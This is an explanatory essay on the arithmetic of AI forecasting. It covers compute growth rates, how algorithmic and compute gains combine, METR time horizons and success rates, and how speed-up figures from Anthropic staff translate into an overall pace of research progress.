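Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that run at about 2 GHz, or two billion clock ticks a second. The units cancel and leave a ratio of ten million. People often conclude from this ratio that a machine mind would think ten million times faster than a human one.

The division is correct, but a clock tick and a nerve impulse are different amounts of work. On Carlsmith's figures, a neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, and modelling the effect of one impulse at one synapse takes 1 to 100 FLOP. Modelling one impulse across all of a neuron's synapses therefore takes between a thousand and a million FLOP, far more than a processor core completes in one tick. The choice of 200 impulses a second is also arbitrary, since it is a maximum. Using Carlsmith's average of 0.1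 to 1 impulse a second would raise the ratio to between 2 and 20 billion, even though the machines would be no faster.

Counted in operations per second, however, the brain is faster. The $10,000 graphics chip that Carlsmith uses as an example performs up to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, a tenth of the estimate for the brain. Computer hardware is therefore either millions of times faster than a brain or ten times slower, depending on the unit of work.

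A better comparison uses the same task on both sides. Cotra gives the average speed of English conversation as 2.5 words a second. Commercial language models commonly write about 100 tokens, or 75 words, a second, which is 30 times as fast as speech. Specialised chips have run some models at a few thousand tokens a second, close to a thousand times as fast as speech. A ten-million-fold advantage would mean 25 million words a second. Most of the gap comes from the computation each word requires. At 100 tokens a second, a 2 GHz chip goes through 20 million clock cycles per token.

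The claim that machines would think ten million times faster therefore fails, though a large advantage in speed remains. Yudkowsky draws a narrower conclusion from the slowness of neurons, which is that a machine could need fewer total operations than a brain for the same task. A brain can take no more than about 100 sequential steps in a moment of perception, so it has to do a great deal in parallel. A fast serial machine can imitate parallel work, but the reverse is not generally true. This argument still holds after the change of unit, but it doesn't show how many fewer operations the machine would need.

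### How the choice of models changes the growth rate

OpenAI based its doubling time of 3.4 months on about 15 models. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) repeated the estimate with more than 120 models and found a doubling time of about six months. Growth rates in Epoch AI's later analyses vary with the models included and the start date. "Frontier" models here are those among the ten largest by training compute when they were released, except in the row for language models since 2020, which uses the top five.

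| Models and period | Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's selection, 2012–2018 | 11.5 | 3.4 months | 200,000 times |
| Notable language models, 2017–2024 | 9.5 | 3.7 months | 77,000 times |
| Frontier models, 2010–2020 | 6.9 | 4.3 months | 16,000 times |
| Frontier language models since 2020 | 5 | 5.2 months | 3,100 times |
| Frontier models, 2018–2024, without two AlphaGo systems | 4.2 | 5.8 months | 1,300 times |
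| Frontier models, 2018–2024, with them | 3.3 | 7.0 months | 390 times |
| Notable models of all kinds, 2010–2020 | 3.2 | 7.2 months | 340 times |

The differences come from which years and systems each trend includes. Language models started small in 2017 and grew quickly until they caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020, so a trend that starts in 2017 includes a one-time catch-up. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems for playing the board game Go, used far more compute than anything else of their time, mostly to simulate games. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards.

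OpenAI's trend ended on one of these outliers, AlphaGo Zero, which was published in October 2017 and took about 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. GPT-3 took only twice as much two and a half years later. If the 3.4-month doubling had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in March 2023 would have taken more than 4,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 did. The figure was a fair description of the models OpenAI chose, but it fails as a forecast. OpenAI made a more cautious claim, that nobody should be confident the trend would stop "in the short term".

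Epoch AI's growth range of 4 to 5 times a year has been more accurate. Starting from GPT-3, it gives between 1 and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for March 2023, and GPT-4 took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Extending the calculation to July 2025, when Grok 4 came out, gives roughly 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which includes the estimate for Grok 4. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year.

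Even the current growth rate of 5 times a year is for total training compute, not speed. Epoch AI also found that training runs have been getting longer by a factor of 1.4 a year, so the speed of the hardware they use has grown only about 3.6 times a year (5 divided by 1.4). Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. If they don't add chips faster to compensate, growth in total compute will fall from 5 to 3.6 times a year, and its doubling time will rise from 5.2 to 6.5 months.

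Chip supply grows more slowly still. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI, so the largest training runs have been taking a growing share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, growth in the leading companies' computing power should move closer to that of total production once they hold a much larger share, perhaps within a few years.

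### Why growth factors multiply

Suppose training compute grows 4.5 times a year and better algorithms make each operation 3 times as effective every year. After one year, a developer has 4.5 times as many operations, and each does the work of 3 old ones, so effective compute has grown 13.5 times. Adding the factors instead of multiplying them gives only 7.5, and the error compounds. Over four years, effective compute grows about 33,000 times at 13.5 times a year, but only about 3,200 times at 7.5.

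The logarithms of growth factors add, so forecasters like to count in orders of magnitude. A factor of 4.5 is 0.65 orders of magnitude and a factor of 3 is 0.48, which add up to 1.13 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 13.5. If compute doubles every 5.5 months and algorithmic efficiency doubles every 7.6 months, effective compute doubles every 3.2 months, which is neither the sum nor the product of the two doubling times.

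Multiplying gains is right only if each keeps its full size when combined with the others, and individual improvements in algorithms often don't. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total gain of 21.7 times over an older design, but the measured total was 7.9 times.

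The factor of 3 for algorithms also combines different measurements. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources with similar halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is for the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the third comes from the falling prices of open models, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. Prices reflect the cost of running a model, so the third figure doesn't independently confirm the first.

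### Counting orders of magnitude in *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used this kind of addition in a well-known forecast, *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each add about half an order of magnitude a year. Effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and Aschenbrenner compared the first model to a preschooler and the second to a smart high-schooler. He forecast a further 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5, and concluded that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by then.

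The addition is sound, and the rates look reasonable. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the total is 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, or 4.7 in four years. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest known training runs grew by 1.4 orders of magnitude in 28 months. That is about 0.6 a year, slightly above Aschenbrenner's 0.5.

Aschenbrenner also counted on gains from "unhobbling", or changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as reasoning step by step or using tools. These gains have no natural unit, so nobody can add them to the total without converting them first. One way is to estimate how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, or one order of magnitude. But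 the answer depends on the test, and reasoning models need more compute to run, which a figure for training compute leaves out.

If anything, omitting these gains makes the forecast too low. If training compute grew by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year throughout, the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 9 points per order of magnitude of compute for older models (6 points a year) and about 20 for reasoning models (14 points a year).

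The weak step is from orders of magnitude to abilities. A high-schooler ranks above a preschooler, but the distance between them has not been measured, and neither has the distance from high-schooler to AI researcher. A second rise of 5 orders of magnitude multiplies effective compute by as much as the first, but this doesn't show whether it brings an equal gain in ability, or whether that gain is enough to do research. Aschenbrenner's argument supports expecting another large improvement, but only weakly supports expecting AI to reach a particular level by 2027.

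### Whether algorithmic progress depends on scale

Adding orders of magnitude assumes that a better algorithm saves the same factor of compute at every size of training run, which may not be true. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that saves a factor of 2 at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and a factor of 1,000 at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who fitted equations to the results of past models. They found that, in their data, changes in algorithms had very little effect on how steeply performance improves with scale, and they left that effect out of their main model. Gundlach and colleagues tested the question by training transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design, at a range of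 small sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at an easier performance target to 29 times at a harder one, which takes more compute to reach.

Extending these curves to the scale of 2023 models gave a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, compared with less than 100 times at small scale. The switch to transformers gave a gain of 352 times, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data gave 3.7 times. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

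Ho and colleagues found a total gain of 22,000 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare the two results as 2.83 and 2.1 times a year "over the same time period", but the periods differ: a gain of 22,000 times takes 9.6 years at 2.83 times a year, while a gain of 3,360 times takes 10.9 years at 2.1. Over any common period, the larger total implies a continuous growth rate 1.23 times the smaller one, not 1.4 times as the yearly factors suggest. The two studies therefore disagree more about what caused past progress than about how fast it was.

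Gundlach and colleagues also show that the rate depends on the model chosen for comparison. They consider a series of increasingly large transformers, all with the same improvement that halves the compute needed. The series improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but by 0% a year against ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them is always a factor of 2. The series includes no new inventions, so all the apparent progress against LSTMs comes from increasing compute.

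Cotra's low estimate resulted from a similar choice of reference. Cotra relied mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. Hernandez and Brown warn that 44 might be far too low as a measure of progress, because it covers only an ability that existed in 2012 and not those that became possible later.

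If gains depend on scale, "3 times a year" holds only while compute keeps growing. The 63% figure assumes that compute grows 4.1 times a year, which implies that the gain rises with roughly the 0.35 power of compute. Suppose, as an illustration, that the same power applies to current models. Growth of 5 times a year in compute would then account for a factor of 1.75 out of the 3, leaving about 1.7 from new ideas:

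| Yearly growth in physical compute | Effective compute with a fixed 3 times a year | Effective compute if gains depend on scale |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 15 times | 15 times |
| 2.5 times | 7.5 times | 5.9 times |
| None | 3 times | 1.7 times |

The evidence for the last column is limited. Gundlach and colleagues used models with at most 29 million parameters, so their result for 2023 is a long extrapolation and is sensitive to small errors in the slope for LSTMs. They ran no experiments on training data and stopped at innovations from 2023, before reasoning models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another possible reason. Researchers may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected more compute. With a fixed supply of compute, they might have found more algorithms that work at small scale, in which case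 the 1.7 would be too low.

If the benefit of better algorithms depends on the scale of compute, forecasts in which compute keeps growing at its present rate change little, including the part of *Situational Awareness* that runs to 2027. Forecasts change most if they have algorithms improving much faster than compute grows. Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to fit a decade of algorithmic progress, 5 orders of magnitude or more, into a year or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* contrasts two equations for the effect of such progress. In the usual one, capability is *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute, so a hundredfold rise in *A* has the same effect as a hundredfold rise in *T*. In the extreme scale-dependent case, capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*. If *A* and *T* both start at 100, raising *A* to 10,000 then doesn't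 increase capability until *T* rises too.

Gundlach and colleagues name *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and GATE, an economic model of automation, among the forecasts that assume steady efficiency gains whatever the level of compute. Their result also changes the expected effect of limits on computing power. If efficiency tripled every year regardless of compute, a cap on the size of training runs would not slow algorithmic progress, and smaller developers would catch up with today's leaders on a predictable schedule. A cap would slow algorithmic progress too if gains depend on scale, and developers with little compute would fall further behind.

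## Capability curves measured in hours of human work

Forecasters need a measure of what models can do, as well as of the compute used to train them. The best known is METR's time horizon, which is measured in hours of human work. METR's latest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The task length is in working time, while the doubling time is in calendar months. To use either figure, a reader also needs to know how often the models succeed and at what kind of work.

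### From human completion times to a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer program can mark as passed or failed. The METR researcher David Rein gives examples in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Picking the file most likely to contain a password takes a person a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a language model after someone has scrambled part of it takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours.

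To measure how long a task takes humans, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5. Using the geometric mean keeps one slow worker from dominating the result. Thomas Kwa, who co-led the original study, wrote in a METR note that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

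The people METR pays are new to each task, and METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who already knew the project would often finish sooner. The hours also measure a task's length, not every kind of difficulty. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, pointed out that someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation may do it as quickly as someone else multiplies two numbers by hand. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure, because models can already answer questions that very few people can, yet fail at ordinary tasks with many steps.

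Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results. The chance *p* that the model succeeds at a task of human length *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that best match the model's successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a success probability of one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer.

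### Three clocks

METR's chart has human working time on the vertical axis and each model's release date on the horizontal axis. It doesn't show how long the model itself takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a 40-hour horizon might therefore finish a 40-hour task in a day or less, and the claim that such a model "can work on its own for a week" misreads the chart.

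Running a model for longer doesn't lengthen its time horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is one that people can't easily split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals another fault.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR estimates each model's time horizon without using its release date. Release dates are used only for the trend, which could have been flat or falling, so the exponential growth comes from the data and not from the method.

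The growth rate depends on which releases the trend includes. METR's original chart showed a doubling about every seven months, for models released from 2019 to early 2025. Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) both give the original figure as four months, but that figure came from later models. The new doubling time of 3.6 months means that horizons are growing 1.9 times as fast as they would with a seven-month doubling time, but only 1.1 times as fast as with a four-month one.

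### How long a month is

In METR's figures, a month of work is 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour days. A calendar month has about 730 hours, including nights and weekends. The website AI Productivity confuses the two when it argues that a month-long software project "is rarely one continuous 720-hour task". The error doesn't affect its argument, which is that a project consists of smaller tasks that agents can do in parallel. But anyone who waits for a 730-hour horizon before expecting month-long tasks will be late by 2.1 doublings, or 15 months at the seven-month doubling time and almost 8 months at the newer one.

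Weeks cause the same trouble. A work week is about 40 hours, while a calendar week is 168, almost exactly METR's month.

The table projects the trend from two starting points. The first is 16 hours in May 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. The second is the work week reported in November, taken as 40 hours.

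| Starting point | Doubling time | Reaches 167 hours | Reaches 730 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, May 2026 | 3.6 months | May 2027 | around the start of 2028 |
| 16 hours, May 2026 | 7 months | April 2028 | July 2029 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 7 months | February 2028 | April 2029 |

Starting from 16 hours, the choice of doubling time changes the projected date for reaching a working month (167 hours) by almost a year. Confusing working hours with calendar hours changes it by about as much. All four projected dates for 167 hours fall before 2030, the year the trend in METR's original study reached a working month. They would be earlier still if each doubling took less time than the last.

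A forecast of the horizon can be off by many hours but only a few months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes an early 2026 forecast that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. It soon looked too low, because METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after the previous record holder. AI Productivity reports a later prediction by Ajeya Cotra of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026. The 40 hours reported in November is 0.7 doublings above 24 and 1.3 doublings below 100. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, both gaps are less than five months of growth.

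### What changes with the success rate

A time horizon without a success rate has no definite meaning. Solving METR's equation for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

*t<sub>p</sub>* = *h* (1/*p* − 1)<sup>1/*β*</sup>

For 80% success, the term in brackets is a quarter. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model, in which each extra minute of a task adds the same risk of a mistake that ruins it. This is a constant hazard rate, but per hour of human working time instead of per year. The chance of success halves with every additional *h* hours, so *h* is a half-life, and

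*t<sub>p</sub>* = *h* log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*)

In Ord's model, the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 0.014 times it. In METR's formula, these ratios can differ between AI models. The table compares the two formulas for a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The slope of 0.6 is an illustrative value that roughly matches METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Success rate | METR's formula, slope 0.6 | Constant hazard |
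|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 11 minutes | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 10 minutes |

The two models differ by a factor of three at 80% and by a factor of 30 at 99%, and METR's data can't show which is more accurate at 99%. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost none of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no AI model could reach 99%, so every AI model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

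Even the 80% horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. Failing a very easy task has a large effect on a fitted logistic curve. In a research note from March 2026, METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Despite the better record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. For a slope of 0.6, applying both changes in full would raise the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from 0.10 to 0.31, almost the same as Ord's.

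A 50% success rate can also be an average over some tasks that a model always solves and others that it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. But five attempts by GPT-5 would solve at most about two-thirds of these tasks, because it always failed at the rest. This counts against Ord's model as a literal account of each attempt, though it can still describe average success across many tasks.

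### Other kinds of work, and other ways of testing

A horizon of 40 hours applies to tasks like METR's. When METR used the same method in other areas, it found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If horizons grew at the same rate in both areas, visual computer use would be three to four years behind if they doubled every seven months, and about 1.6 to 2 years behind if they doubled every 3.6 months.

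The test conditions can affect a time horizon as much as the model being tested. Faisal credits GPT-6 Astra with a time horizon of a work week, while *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts it at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimates differ by a factor of 60 to 160, but they don't contradict each other, because the second test used different tasks and required the model to answer without first writing out its reasoning (its chain of thought). A headline that gave only the model's name and "time horizon" could use either figure.

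For forecasts of automated AI research, the most important comparison is with the work researchers actually do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-based estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as 16 minutes and 9 minutes, so the METR-based estimates for the same models were about 9 hours and 6 hours.

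Naam also gives ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, which compare the internal data with an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on September 1. Google's internal horizon is 9 minutes in both calculations, so its ratio rises from 41 to 177 only because the two horizons no longer come from the same model. The ratio of 41 is the better measure of how much harder real work is than a benchmark.

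Either ratio is enough to show that METR's chart doesn't give the length of ordinary research tasks that AI can finish. The ratios don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, and METR expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the ratio stayed at 33, the trend would still be useful, because real work would follow the benchmark with a fixed delay of about 18 months at the current rate. But Faisal reports Naam's finding that the gap has roughly tripled since June. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and nobody can use METR's trend to predict when research will be automated. The evidence for a widening gap covers only a few months so far.

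The gap looks smaller at lower success rates. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. If those are hours of human work, the 50% horizon on such tasks is roughly two to three hours. METR's figure of 40 hours is about 13 to 20 times as long, although the two figures may not come from the same model.

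### Why the trend is firmer than any single horizon

METR first gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of the interval is 11 times the bottom, or 3.5 doublings, which is about two years of progress at a seven-month doubling time. Kwa wrote that the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last one.

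The main cause is a shortage of long tasks. Critics counted only 14 tasks one to four hours long in the original set, although the best models' horizons were in that range for much of 2025, so one or two extra successes could noticeably change a model's horizon. METR enlarged the set in January 2026, which narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5. But it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had to estimate the rest. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November 2026 set are also estimates.

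A few tasks can still change a result. Without METR's public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model did so well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The drop in the horizon is 0.7 doublings, or five months of progress at the seven-month rate.

Errors like these affect the trend much less, because the original tasks spanned a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings. If every long task were half as long as METR estimated, the total would shrink by one doubling in 13, and the estimated doubling time would change by about 8%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertain human times and for people who failed a task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But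 individual horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the failures were counted, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Kwa stands by the conclusions that depend on the long-run trend: a time horizon is a useful way to compare AI with people, rough estimates spread over several orders of magnitude are enough to show the rate of improvement, and the original study did well at estimating the slope and projecting the date of a one-month horizon. Kwa is less sure how much progress sped up in 2025, because that depends on the longest tasks. A consistent error in their estimated lengths would distort a short recent trend far more than a six-year one. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could also bias the doubling time.

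Equal growth in hours need not mean equal growth in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length above 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens comparisons between early doublings and recent ones. It matters less for comparing recent doublings with each other, since the best models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

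### What a horizon implies about delegating work

Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, so people can't hand over every task shorter than a model's horizon. Kwa lists the assumption that they can among the common misreadings. In Ord's model, a 40-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds to about 70 minutes at 98%. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, it corresponds to about 4 minutes.

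A model that succeeds at a task 50% of the time can still save a person time if the result is quick to check. Suppose the task takes a person two hours, and the person redoes every failure. If checking takes 20 minutes, the person spends 80 minutes on average and saves a third of the time. If checking takes an hour, the person saves nothing. The claim that AI can usefully take on tasks of a given length therefore holds for work that is quick to check, such as code with good automatic tests, but not for work that takes almost as long to check as to do.

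Kwa also warns that doubling a model's horizon need not double the amount of work it automates, because a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix. METR likewise says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job with an eight-hour day. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people, knowledge built up over time, and results that no program can score.

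OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) made a more careful claim. It announced that the company had an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition specifies whose time it measures, what kind of task it covers and who is in charge. It omits the success rate, so it is compatible with agents failing more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they attempt alone. The claim supports delegating some research tasks that would take a person days, but not leaving research projects to AI.

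Tests on less well-defined work support the same limit. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. For its November report, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models had still improved on this task. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". These ratings order the models but don't measure the distance between them, so nobody can calculate a doubling time for this kind of judgment or project a date for it from the trend in hours.

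## Turning years of progress and speed-up factors into calendar time

A trend in time horizons gives a date only if progress continues at its present pace, but many forecasters expect AI to speed up its own development. They often state the distance to a capability in "years of progress". A year of progress is the amount the field achieves in one calendar year at some baseline pace. At a faster pace, the same amount takes less time.

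The progress multiplier *m* is the number of years of progress, at a stated baseline pace, that researchers make in one calendar year. To find how long a stretch of progress will take, divide it into steps of size Δ*p*, divide each step by the multiplier in force at the time, and add up the results:

*T* = Δ*p*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub> + Δ*p*<sub>2</sub>/*m*<sub>2</sub> + Δ*p*<sub>3</sub>/*m*<sub>3</sub> + …

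Suppose a capability is five years of progress away, and the multiplier is 1 for the first year of progress, then 2, 4, 5 and 10. The five steps take 12, 6, 3, 2.4 and 1.2 months, or 24.6 months in total. Dividing five years by the average multiplier, 4.4, gives less than 14 months, which is too short because the slow steps take up most of the calendar time. Raising the last multiplier from 10 to 100 would save about a month, while raising the first from 1 to 2 would save six.

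A simple average of multipliers is correct when each one applies to the same amount of calendar time. One calendar year at a multiplier of 1 and another at a multiplier of 3 produce four years of progress in two calendar years, an average multiplier of 2. Similarly, a century of progress in a decade is an average multiplier of 10.

### Time saved, speed, output and overall pace

People often confuse four measures of how much AI helps. The first two, the fraction of time saved and the speed-up factor, describe a single task. If AI saves a fraction *f* of the time a task takes, the person doing it is 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Saving half the time doubles the person's speed, saving 90% multiplies it by ten, and saving 95% multiplies it by twenty. "20% faster" is ambiguous because it can mean 1.2 times the speed or 20% less time, which is 1.25 times the speed.

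How much a faster task raises output per person depends on the task's share of the work. If a fraction *c* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest is unchanged, the whole job becomes 1/(1 − *c* + *c*/*s*) times as fast. If coding is half the work and becomes 8 times as fast, output rises by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8, and even instant coding would only double it.

The overall pace of progress also depends on computing power. Researchers need it to test ideas, and developers train larger models with it even when nobody has a new idea. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

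(labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (computing power for research)<sup>0.45</sup>

With the same computing power, researchers who get 1.8 times as much done make software progress 1.4 times as fast. If software accounts for half of all progress and larger training runs for the other half, overall progress is only 1.2 times as fast.

| Measure | Value when coding becomes 8 times faster |
|---|---|
| Time saved on coding | 87.5% |
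| Speed of coding | 8 times |
| Output per researcher | 1.8 times |
| Rate of software progress | 1.4 times |
| Overall pace of progress | 1.2 times |

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This is a quantity of code, so it can't be used directly in the calculation above. If each research result still needed as much code as before, even instant coding could at most have doubled researchers' output of code. So they must be using more code per result or writing code that contributes little.

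Thomas Kwa of METR analysed the figure in July 2026. In Kwa's simplest model, research output is the square root of the product of code and all other work, which fits researchers who spent half their time coding before AI. Eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or 2.8, times the research output. The result hardly changed when Kwa varied how easily extra code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, people must be coding more than 20 times faster to produce that much of it, which frees time for other work. If it is a good substitute, a smaller gain in coding speed would explain the eightfold rise.

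The result is more sensitive to how much the code is worth. In a METR trial that allowed AI on some tasks and not on others, ten developers who did both kinds of task wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83, a rough central value, gives 4.4 times as much working code, which raises research output to 2.1 times what it was. A colleague of Kwa's was more doubtful. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of it has almost no value, there is only 2.7 times as much useful code, and research output is 1.6 times what it was. Kwa's own estimate was about 2.5.

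We can accept the claim that Anthropic's staff write 8 times as much code, but it doesn't show that they do 8 times as much research. It supports a roughly twofold gain in research, though it is quite uncertain whether the true gain is higher or lower.

### What staff surveys add

In April 2026, Anthropic ran an opt-in poll asking technical staff how much faster they worked with its model Claude Mythos Preview. The geometric mean of the 130 answers was about 4x. Anthropic still put its overall progress multiplier below 2x, and estimated that reaching 2x by making staff faster would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40x.

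Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a much lower requirement, with a labour uplift of about 10 being enough to double the overall pace. Round numbers from Anthropic's safety policy illustrate the argument. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 9. Two years of progress in one would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. If compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to improve by a factor of 27, which is three years' worth of progress at the usual rate. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of software progress takes 3², or 9, times the labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 because researchers who move faster also use up the easy ideas faster.

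Kwa had used Greenblatt's formula to calculate that an uplift of 3.5 is enough for a doubling. Part of the gap between this figure and Cotra's 10 arises because they refer to doublings of different things. Kwa's figure is for research and development alone and leaves out the contribution of larger training runs. Under the same formula, tripling software progress takes an uplift of 7.4, which is not far from Cotra's figure. This difference doesn't explain Anthropic's 40. The same calculation gives 40 only if the exponent on labour is about 0.3, so Anthropic apparently thought that researchers' time mattered less, and computing power more, than Cotra does.

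According to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12 by November. Assuming an even split between software and compute, that implies an overall multiplier of 2.2 with an exponent of 0.5, or about 1.5 with an exponent of 0.3. Whether the reported uplift implies more or less than a doubling therefore depends on the exponent.

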